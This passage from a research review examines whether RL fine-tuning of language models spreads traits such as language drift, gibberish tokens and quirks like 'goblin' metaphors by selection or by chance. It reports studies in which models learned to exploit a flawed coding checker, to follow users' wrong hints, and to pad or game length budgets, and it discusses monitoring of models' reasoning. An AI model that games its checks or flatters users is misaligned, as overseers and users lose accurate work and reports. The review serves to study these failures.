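RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than SFT did, even when accuracy was similar. There was almost no difference for Qwen. This fits the idea that RLVR can produce more language drift than SFT, but guessing an answer from partial reasoning is an indirect test of readability. Clear reasoning would score badly if the decisive calculation came at the end. The outside readers may also have been trained on many GSM8K-style solutions, which would make the SFT reasoning easier for them to predict.

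The sample outputs are awkward but readable. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount, and the RLVR-trained Llama began, "The total cost of the dog is $100", before correctly answering $70. In another, it had to find two fewer than 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Both are much easier to follow than the most garbled text from frontier models. Models this small can't learn very difficult tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether harder training would have produced less readable text.

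The researchers also checked whether the models used their reasoning by replacing a model's chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem. This made the original answer much less likely. In one RLVR-trained Llama run, its probability fell by an average of 0.69. The content of the reasoning therefore affected the answer, and through it the reward. Selection could act on the reasoning as a whole, though some features of the wording may still have been neutral.

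### Whether the seeds went separate ways

Sullivan and Koller interpret the self-legibility results as evidence that each RLVR run developed its own way of writing. Llama and Gemma runs trained by RLVR were less legible to one another than runs trained by SFT. If they are right, a model might monitor another's reasoning poorly even when both had the same starting point and training data. Such differences in writing between runs would also suggest that chance played a large role, though they wouldn't rule out selection.

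The evidence for this is rather weak. All five SFT runs imitated the same worked solutions, so they had a shared style to converge on, while the RLVR runs had none. Outside readers also found the RLVR reasoning harder to predict, which could lower mutual legibility even if every run had changed in the same way. The gap between RLVR and SFT was smaller with related readers than with outside ones in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma. We would expect this if the RLVR runs still had something in common, though the two groups of readers also differed in other ways. A more direct test would compare how well each run predicts answers from its own reasoning with how well it predicts them from the reasoning of other seeds.

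Other evidence suggests that some of the change is shared. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that, in released models, RLVR changed much the same regions of the network in different runs from the same starting model. This doesn't directly contradict Sullivan and Koller, because changes in the same place can still affect behaviour differently. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), GRPO training on Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian versions of mathematics problems moved models' reasoning back toward the main language of their original training. Undirected drift would not produce a shift in such a predictable direction.

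### Why drift might accompany novel tasks

The first and third theorems don't explain why Qwen's reasoning stayed as legible under RLVR as under SFT while the other two models' reasoning did not. Sullivan and Koller propose that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. RLVR can make a model's existing solutions more common if it already solves a task some of the time, but on a novel task the model has to find new ways of reasoning, which may bring new ways of writing.

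Sullivan and Koller classify the models by their abilities before training. Base models tend to answer the question and then invent and answer further questions, but the checker graded only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases, and its last answer was right in another 20%. It could therefore have reached about 61% just by learning to stop, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its improvement to 79%. On the same measure, Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which they regard as clear signs of new behaviour.

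But a low starting score doesn't establish that the solutions were new. RLVR sampled 64 or 128 rollouts per problem, and a model that only occasionally solves a problem can improve by making those solutions more common. A stricter test of novelty is whether the starting model ever solves the problem in a large number of attempts. The comparison also rests on one dataset and three models, and only Qwen represents the familiar case. Qwen is larger than the others and had different original training, so something other than familiarity with the task may have kept its reasoning legible. Training one model on both easy and hard problems would be a much better test.

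### RL's Razor

Any account of language drift has to fit the evidence that RL usually changes a model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. As RL improved the model's performance on each new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. When SFT reached similar performance, those scores fell considerably.

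Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own outputs. A method that trained only on the model's own correct outputs behaved like GRPO, while one that trained on fixed sets of right and wrong examples behaved like SFT. They use the name "RL's Razor" for the principle that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL is biased towards those closest to the starting model in KL divergence.

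Their theory explains why. Sampling outputs from the starting model and discarding every failure gives the closest policy that always succeeds. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the KL divergence from that policy to the starting model is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 9.2 when p is one in 10,000. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the closest successful policy under certain conditions, though neural networks don't generally meet them. Practice can depart from the theorem when GRPO is used, for example, because GRPO tends to favour whichever correct solution is already more common, while the closest policy would keep all the correct solutions in their original proportions.

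The formula supports part of the novel-task hypothesis, since learning a task that the model rarely solves requires a larger change from the starting model. But a larger change need not make the reasoning harder to read. The successful policy closest to the starting model writes only what that model would have written when it succeeded. If those solutions were clear, the theory doesn't imply that training would make them obscure.

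Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL stays closer to the starting model than SFT does also doesn't contradict the legibility results. They measured distance from the starting model, while Sullivan and Koller were interested in distance from human language. Sullivan and Koller's SFT runs learned from ordinary worked solutions, so SFT can move a model further from where it began while keeping its writing more conventional.

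Shenfeld and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget. The fit was closer in a small image-recognition experiment (R² = 0.96) than in language models (R² = 0.71). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found mixed results. On one dataset, models that diverged more often forgot less, but each correlation used only six data points.

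RL's advantage over SFT seems to shrink in absolute terms when tasks are unfamiliar. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model on five recent tasks it found difficult, one after another. With GRPO, average accuracy was 59% on each task just after training on it and 48% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 63% to 40%. RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but it caused a good deal. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that learning hard problems led to forgetting easy ones. Both results concern lost abilities rather than unreadable reasoning, but they suggest that the small changes Shenfeld and colleagues observed depend partly on the task.

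*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism for drift on novel tasks. In its mathematical model, a poor starting model may gain no clear advantage from taking the right step, because it is likely to go wrong later anyway. Flawed chains of thought that sometimes reach the correct answer can then earn more reward, and training makes them more common. Llama's "2 - 25 = 23" could have spread this way, since the checker tests only the 23. This would be selection for reasoning that works often enough, though chance may determine which flawed habits appear first in each run.

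## Traits that spread because they accompany correct answers

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. Soubki and colleagues showed that the same equation applies to a language model during RL, and used it to track how traits spread. However, the equation counts changes due to chance as selection, so it can't show that a trait spread because it accompanied correct answers unless other evidence rules out drift.

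### The Price equation for one update

Each output has a trait score s, such as 1 if it contains Chinese and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score, with each output counted in proportion to its probability. An update changes an output's probability from P to P′, and the ratio ω = P′/P is the output's weight. A weight of 1.2 means the output has become 20% more likely. The average weight under the old probabilities is always 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1.

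The new trait level is the sum of P′ × s′ over all outputs, where s′ is the score after the update. Substituting P′ = Pω and s′ = s + Δs turns this into the average of ωs plus the average of ωΔs. Subtracting the old level T then gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ωΔs,

because the average of ωs minus T is the covariance of ω and s when the average weight is 1.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when outputs with the trait have gained probability at the expense of outputs without it. The transmission term covers changes in the scores. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a sentence that contains Chinese before an update still contains Chinese afterwards. It may not be zero for an internal feature, because the updated network can respond differently to the same text.

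Suppose a model has four possible outputs for a prompt, and an update makes the correct ones 20% more likely and the wrong ones 20% less likely.

| Output | Contains Chinese | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct | No | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong | No | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of outputs with Chinese rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The covariance is (0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8) − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which matches the change. Chinese becomes more common because it appears in 60% of the correct outputs and only 20% of the wrong ones, even though the update does not depend on language.

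### Chance also produces a covariance

Suppose all four outputs have a probability of 0.25. Chinese is equally common in correct and wrong outputs, so it is a neutral trait. But training uses a sample of outputs, which by chance might contain only the correct output with Chinese and the wrong output without it. An update could raise the correct one to 0.30, lower the wrong one to 0.20 and leave the other two unchanged. Chinese would go from 50% to 55% of outputs. This increase is neutral drift, but the covariance would also be 0.05, so the whole increase would appear in the selection term.

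The equation doesn't show the difference because it starts from the updated model and only adds up what changed. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence rather than a law of evolution, and Soubki and colleagues also present it as a form of accounting. The selection term also includes side effects. If a model forgot some of its English while learning a game, garbled messages would have weights above 1, and the loss of grammar would be counted as selection.

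Soubki and colleagues' definition of hitchhiking has the same problem. They count a trait as a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it and its average covariance over a run isn't zero. For a trait that depends only on the text, the covariances from successive updates add up to the total change. Any such trait that the reward doesn't target therefore counts as a hitchhiker if it ends the run at a different level from where it started, even if it drifted there. The definition also includes untargeted traits that help the model succeed, such as longer reasoning.

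One way to exclude drift would be to use each output's expected weight, averaged over all the batches that training might have sampled at that point. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov(ω, s) = Cov(expected ω, s) + Cov(ω − expected ω, s).

The part with the expected weights is the systematic change. Chance contributes the part with the deviations, which averages zero over the possible batches. In the example with four equally likely outputs, the expected change is zero because the opposite sample was just as likely and would have lowered the use of Chinese by the same amount. Researchers could estimate the systematic change by repeating an update many times from one checkpoint with different batches. That estimate would still include forgetting and other side effects, so they would also need to vary the link between the trait and the reward.

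### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues' toy policy is the clearest case of hitchhiking. An action has the trait if a weighted mix of its hidden quality and independent noise exceeds a threshold, so the trait can't affect reward. Reversing the correlation between the trait and quality reversed the change in the trait. This is better evidence than the overlap between the changes the researchers calculated from the Price equation and the actual trait levels, which algebra guarantees when every probability is known.

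In a language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples. Soubki and colleagues used the toy policy to check how many samples this takes. With at least 64 sampled outputs per update, the estimated change over the whole run was within about 0.5 percentage points of the true change. With fewer samples, the error reached 2.4 points.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options and, in all but one condition, a hint such as "My guess is B." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. Each condition was run with three seeds for 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight responses to each.

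The researchers tested whether training would make the models sycophantic, meaning that they would follow a user's wrong hint. They used 512 separate questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often a model chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong answer. A model that ignored hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

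Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. At the end of training, changing the hint still had almost no effect on models trained with less accurate hints or none. In every condition, the average change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change.

Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Within each seed, all the conditions used the same arithmetic questions in the same order, and only the hints differed. But the experiment isn't a good example of a trait that merely accompanies success, because following hints was itself a useful strategy. Responses could be at most 16 tokens long, which left little room for working out the answer. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, while a model that copies hints that are 50% accurate is right 50% of the time.

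Following a wrong hint never earned reward in training. The models probably learned to do it because they couldn't do the arithmetic well enough to tell wrong hints from right ones. A hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information about the answer, so following it gained the models nothing. When hints were right only 10% of the time, a model could do slightly better by avoiding the suggested option, since each of the others would be right 30% of the time, but the models don't seem to have learned to do this.

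A cleaner test of hitchhiking would give the model enough space to solve the problems, and would make the hints more accurate on the ones it could already solve. Agreement with the hint would then accompany correct answers without causing them.

### Features that were neutral only at the start

Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features in Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Before training, ten of these correlated strongly with reward, five positively (about 0.26) and five negatively (about −0.38). The researchers measured all the features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, so a given text produced the same feature scores throughout training and the transmission term was zero.

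Positively correlated features generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training questions kept improving, from about 16% over the first three batches to 63% over the last three. Across the ten correlated features, the changes estimated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the changes measured in separate samples, with a slope of 1.02.

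This close agreement shows that 512 sampled outputs are enough to estimate the covariance well. It doesn't show that reward caused the changes, because the equation holds whatever the cause. Features generally moved in the direction their initial correlation with reward would suggest, which is more informative about the cause.

The other five features, which had almost no initial correlation with reward, served as controls. A second version of the experiment, in which the researchers trained every layer, suggests that some of them weren't neutral. They measured the first three updates again with fresh samples, and adding their selection and transmission terms gives these changes for the controls:

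| Control feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10288 | −0.045 | −0.033 | −0.038 |
| 14034 | −0.059 | −0.055 | −0.053 |
| 15128 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.003 |
| 22996 | −0.115 | +0.028 | 0.000 |
| 1703 | −0.011 | −0.017 | −0.019 |

These changes are small compared with those of the negatively correlated features, which fell by about 0.4 to 0.9. But features 10288 and 14034 fell by similar amounts in all three runs, which we would not expect from undirected drift. Feature 22996 fell in one run, rose in another and ended where it started in the third. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the first two runs, so this feature is a reasonable candidate for neutral drift. It is only one of five features, though, and the measurements cover only three updates.

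A seemingly neutral feature might fall in every run because the researchers calculated its correlation with reward across all questions together, while GRPO compares rollouts for the same question. The feature could be more active on easy questions, which would raise the overall correlation, but less active in correct answers to a given question than in incorrect ones, which would lower it. These effects could cancel out, leaving an overall correlation of zero while GRPO steadily suppressed the feature. Shorter outputs could also explain the fall, because each output's score was the feature's highest activation at any token, and the maximum over fewer tokens would tend to be lower.

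The correlations may also not have been exactly zero. Each run used 5,120 rollouts, so selection outweighs chance when the correlation exceeds about 0.014, using the earlier threshold of one over the square root of the number of rollouts. Soubki and colleagues estimated the correlations from two sets of up to 1,200 outputs each, where the sampling error is about 0.03, so they could have missed a correlation above that threshold.

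Training every layer also made the transmission term important. Feature 27505 correlated with reward at about +0.26 before training, but its level fell by about 0.05 in each run over the first three updates. Texts that activated the feature became more common, which contributed about +0.10, but the updated network responded less strongly to the same texts, which contributed about −0.15. Tracking only the overall level would have wrongly suggested that selection was acting against the feature.

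This separation isn't possible for a trait such as mixing languages. The text alone determines whether an output contains Chinese, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance includes both the effect of reward and any side effect of changed weights.

### Forecasts from the starting model

The Price equation requires the probabilities after an update, so it can't forecast what the update will do. The AI company Reflection developed a formula that uses measurements from before RL begins. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the training of Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. The company trained Beam to be safe, accurate and helpful, first by SFT and then by RL, with some of the rewards coming from other models acting as judges. It wanted to predict which bad habits present after SFT would spread during RL.

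Let π be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour. The behaviour's selective advantage g is the mean reward of rollouts with it minus the mean reward of rollouts without it, measured in within-group standard deviations. Advantages in GRPO average zero within a group, so rollouts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg. If π is 0.25 and g is 0.4, these are +0.3 and −0.1.

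Reflection assumes that each kind of rollout gains log-weight in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its mean advantage. The gain is then proportional to π(1 − π)g for rollouts with the behaviour and −π(1 − π)g for those without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the log-odds L = ln[π/(1 − π)]:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

Here t is the number of batches and κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Reflection measures π and g at step 0 from a few dozen groups of scored rollouts. It fits κη on one completed run and reuses that value for later runs.

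This is close to the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which more successful types grow at the expense of less successful ones. It also agrees, up to a constant, with the earlier calculation for a single logit, where the average push was ηρ√(p(1 − p)). The two agree because a behaviour's correlation ρ with advantage equals g√(π(1 − π)).

The push is weakest for behaviours that are very rare or very common. At a frequency of 1% it is about 25 times weaker than at 50%. The formula implies that, for the same selective advantage, a behaviour starting at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%.

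If g is zero, the log-odds don't change, and Reflection describes such behaviours as frozen at the frequency they had after SFT. This follows from the formula and isn't a separate experimental finding. The formula describes the average change and has no term for chance, so it would give the same answer even if neutral behaviours drifted substantially in individual runs.

A few dozen groups would also often be too few to show that g is zero. For example, in 40 groups of 16 rollouts, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time would appear about six times. The standard error of g would then be about 0.4, so a behaviour with a substantial advantage could easily look neutral.

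The best evidence for Reflection's approach concerns the reward itself. A related formula, dR/dt = κησ_R, uses σ_R, the standard deviation of the reward R within groups, to predict how fast R will rise. Over 318 training runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in different parts of the reward, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on how often the starting model succeeded at least once in several attempts.

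For behaviours, Reflection claims only that the formula predicted whether a bad habit would spread or shrink under different reward functions, and it gives no success rate for these forecasts. Still, if a habit goes from spreading to shrinking when only the reward changes, selection is a much better explanation than drift. Reflection used the forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that would suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. The forecasts are limited because they use the value of g from step 0, and a behaviour's advantage may change as the rest of the model improves.

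### When a rare behaviour takes over

Researchers disagree about how much RL changes the dispositions a model has after SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its original training and SFT, but cautions against applying this to other models. Reflection agrees that the model after SFT is informative, but found that how often a behaviour occurs can change dramatically during RL.

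In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on coding problems, using a flawed checker that a program could pass without solving the problem. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 GRPO updates, it passed by exploiting the flaw in about 79% of responses to test problems. When they trained it without the flaw, the rate stayed at about zero. The exploit earned reward directly, so this was ordinary selection. The result shows that a low starting frequency does little to stop a behaviour from spreading when its selective advantage is large.

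A second part of the experiment is closer to hitchhiking. Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to exclude from training every rollout that passed only because of the flaw. They expected this to eliminate the behaviour, but the share of such rollouts still rose slowly to 0.9%. Programs that solved the problem correctly but also contained an attempt to exploit the flaw remained in training, and these attempts became more common even though the programs would have earned the reward without them.

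The filter may have caused this. It removed the attempts to exploit the flaw that came with wrong programs, so most of the attempts left came with correct ones. Trying to exploit the flaw was then associated with success in the remaining data, even if it didn't contribute to that success.

### OpenAI's goblins

Rewards explain some quirks that look like drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The habit had no obvious purpose and became more noticeable over several generations of models.

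The first clue was that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in its "Nerdy" personality, an option users could select that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up at roughly 80 times the rate of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. If the words had been neutral, we would expect a figure closer to half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but comparing outputs for the same task is the right approach because some tasks lead to more mentions of goblins than others.

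The comparison is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't establish that the word itself raised the reward. Goblins may have been common in playful metaphors, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in existing outputs and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the word itself would have been raising the reward, while unchanged scores would mean it spread because it accompanied playful writing.

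Goblins also appeared when nobody had selected the Nerdy personality, which neither possibility explains. OpenAI found that mentions of them rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only with it. The most likely explanation is that the same parameters control the model's style in both conditions.

Reflection had a similar problem. Some of its training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection reduced these questions by adding a penalty to the reward. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the prompts that lacked the relevant reward would have seen no apparent cause for the change.

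The goblins could also spread through SFT. When developers train a model on another model's outputs, it learns to imitate their habits. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and that model mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the examples may not be the whole explanation. But a habit that begins with a reward in one model can already be common in the next before that model's own RL starts.

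## Training experiments with irrelevant or random rewards

If a coin flip determines the reward, no behaviour makes a reward more likely, so every trait is neutral, including accuracy. Training with random rewards is therefore the closest available test of what RL does to a model without selection.

### Random rewards and the spread of code

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several rewards. One was given for correct answers, one for particular wrong answers, and one at random, with a 50% chance for each response regardless of its content. The model's initial accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 steps, accuracy had risen by 29.1 percentage points with the reward for correct answers, 24.1 with the reward for wrong answers and 21.4 with the random reward.

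Shao and colleagues point out that the last result can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses happening to be correct. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so if most of the rewarded responses were correct, most of the penalized ones were too, and the two effects should cancel.

The researchers traced much of the improvement to a behaviour they call code reasoning. The model writes a Python program to solve the problem, then writes out the output it predicts, although it can't run code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code gradually rose to 95.6%.

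Code reasoning seems to help this model. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. But this benefit can't explain why code reasoning spread under random rewards, since correct answers earned nothing extra. The model became more accurate as a side effect of writing more code. With the correct reward, code reasoning also increased at first, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words, which looks like selection rather than drift.

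The rise from 65% to 95.6% is a shift of about 2.5 logits, which would be large for chance alone. Shao and colleagues also gave rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. This consistency suggests a cause other than chance, but four runs are too few to rule chance out.

Random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models, and made some worse. These models either didn't write code or were less accurate when they did. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use Python reduced its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

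### How clipping could favour common outputs

Shao and colleagues suspected that the clipping in GRPO was the cause. Training often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far these can change a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2 times its original value, and a penalized token stops once its probability falls to 0.8 times.

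These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, its upper limit is 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never restricts increases. The lower limit is 0.72, so clipping does restrict some decreases. Under random rewards, increases and decreases would otherwise roughly cancel, so restricting some decreases leaves a small average push in favour of the token. A token that starts at 0.01 can reach both its limits, 0.008 and 0.012.

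To test this, the researchers turned clipping off in three ways. Two of them changed the batch sizes so that training made only one update per batch, which meant the probabilities still had their original values when the update was calculated. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code reasoning over 650 steps. Further unclipped runs with different seeds were very unstable, with some improving and others getting worse.

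The unclipped runs look like neutral drift, but the clipped runs look like a third kind of change, which has a direction even though the reward carries no information. If this is right, clipping, like selection, could make all seeds change in the same direction. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but in the 2026 revision Shao and colleagues give clipping bias as the explanation.

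### Replications that disagree

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the consistent improvement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards using four RL algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely and don't use clipping. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

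RLOO's updates under random rewards are pure noise, so accuracy could have drifted, but it hardly changed. This is evidence that chance alone changes a model slowly over runs of this length, though it comes from few seeds and one model.

The researchers also tested GRPO on a much simpler problem, a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while a basic policy gradient method did not. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased toward common outputs, since nothing about language or mathematics could have caused the result.

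*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a larger sample, with eight random-reward runs from each of 12 checkpoints saved during one model's original training. Performance rose in 28 of these 96 runs, fell in 59 and stayed the same in nine. After correction for the number of tests, no single checkpoint's runs showed a statistically significant tendency to rise or fall. If each run were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of so many declines across all checkpoints would be about one in a thousand. However, the eight runs from a checkpoint share a starting score, so if an evaluation overestimated that score slightly by chance, all eight would appear to decline.

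Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens during training. They also calculated that clipping contributes at least 17 times less to the training objective than the unclipped part does, and concluded that it can't provide a useful learning signal.

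The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares the typical sizes of the two contributions, not their averages. The unclipped contribution averages zero under random rewards, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A contribution 17 times smaller that always pointed in the same direction would match it after about 17² ≈ 290 independent updates. The clipping contribution may be smaller than that or vary in direction, but its size alone doesn't rule it out as a cause.

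Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. Trained without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. A smaller Qwen model didn't improve much. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated during training without improving much.

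Their explanation is based on how much of the push toward correct answers is lost when the reward is random. If n of a group's G rollouts are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. However, a correct reward would have provided a push of the same size, n(G − n)/G, so the average push that remains is zero for strong and weak models alike. The argument explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

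Researchers disagree partly about what the rise in accuracy means. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that considers the matter unresolved, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculations that no model could have memorized. On these, random rewards produced either no improvement or a small, unstable one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differ from those in official releases or standardized evaluations. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it.

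These criticisms make it doubtful that random rewards improve reasoning. They matter less for drift, because something still moved the model toward its memorized solutions or its habit of writing code. Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more outputs. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Both groups' results therefore fit the view that clipping concentrates a policy on outputs that were already likely, although the groups disagree about whether this improves accuracy.

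Random updates can raise or lower entropy on average even without clipping, so noise can have a directional effect here, as in Ratzon and colleagues' networks. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that such updates make the policy more lopsided on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and less lopsided if its probability is above that.

If clipping favours common outputs, it could help explain why a habit already present in 65% of responses becomes even more common, but it poorly explains why a rare habit would. A model that almost always continues an English sentence in English should, if anything, become less likely to switch to Chinese.

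### Trying to produce gibberish

The random-reward experiments mostly measured accuracy. In autumn 2025, researchers on a project in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, studied readability instead. They wanted to find training conditions that would make small models write strange but useful reasoning. They applied GRPO to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and had another language model rate the readability of the models' reasoning from 0 to 100.

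Raising the sampling temperature worked best. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that is normally a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 10,000 times less likely, and a long response has many chances to include one. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens. With both changes, several runs of the smaller model on the GSM8K word problems produced more and more nonsense tokens, while accuracy stayed level or rose. Runs without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, produced little or no nonsense.

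The model seems to have learned to ignore these tokens. They appeared between passages of coherent reasoning, and the steps needed to reach the answer were still in plain language. This is roughly what we would expect of a neutral trait. But many of the same tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different seeds, which undirected drift would not produce. All the runs started from the same model, which may have made certain odd tokens more likely than others from the beginning, and the researchers suggested checking this.

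The entropy bonus complicates the result further because it rewarded the model for being unpredictable. But on a larger and harder set of problems, the model eventually wrote nonsense tokens without the bonus, even when the researchers sampled from it at a normal temperature. Sampling at high temperature during training was apparently enough to cause this. It kept producing odd tokens, and the model learned to work around them.

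The team also rewarded the model for staying close to a token budget, hoping it would compress its reasoning into shorthand. The penalty was 0.002 per token above or below the budget, so missing the budget by 500 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer. When the researchers mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model still used around 270 tokens on problems with a budget of 10, and got 86.5% of them right. In a longer run with a budget of 50 for every problem, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit exactly 50 tokens. Gradually tightening the budget brought responses down to about 180 tokens, and the reasoning generally stayed readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. These runs produced no useful shorthand, although larger models might do better.

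A commenter on the project described the opposite problem, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning kept getting shorter as they trained it to forecast events. The commenter added a penalty for straying from a target length, and higher targets produced stranger text. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it is unsurprising that a model would produce filler when rewarded for writing more than the task needs.

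The remaining experiments changed the KL penalty. A negative coefficient turns it into a reward for moving away from the reference model. Models trained this way often solved the problem normally and then added a long tail of random or repeated tokens, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. This was selection for difference, and adding tokens was the easiest way to produce it. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, however, models with a coefficient of −0.05 often remained readable after two passes through the training problems. Even a direct reward for strangeness had little effect when the model rarely sampled anything strange. Neutral drift also depends on sampling unusual outputs, so a low temperature should slow it too.

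The researchers tested positive coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 and also negative ones. They compared runs that applied the KL term only in the loss with runs that also included it in the reward. Models from the second group were slightly more accurate, but less able to avoid the word "determine" in their reasoning when told to. The researchers used this test as a simple measure of how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning.

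Another commenter expected that, with longer training, a model would start to use its gibberish. Once the model is producing the tokens, sometimes using them meaningfully should earn at least as much reward as producing them at random. This conjecture is untested. If it is correct, a habit could begin by chance and come under selection later. Researchers who examined only the finished model might then see that the habit was useful and wrongly conclude that selection had produced it from the start.

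### What changes inside the model

Wide neutral drift should leave small changes all over a model. Studies of ordinary RL, with informative rewards, have mostly found concentrated ones.

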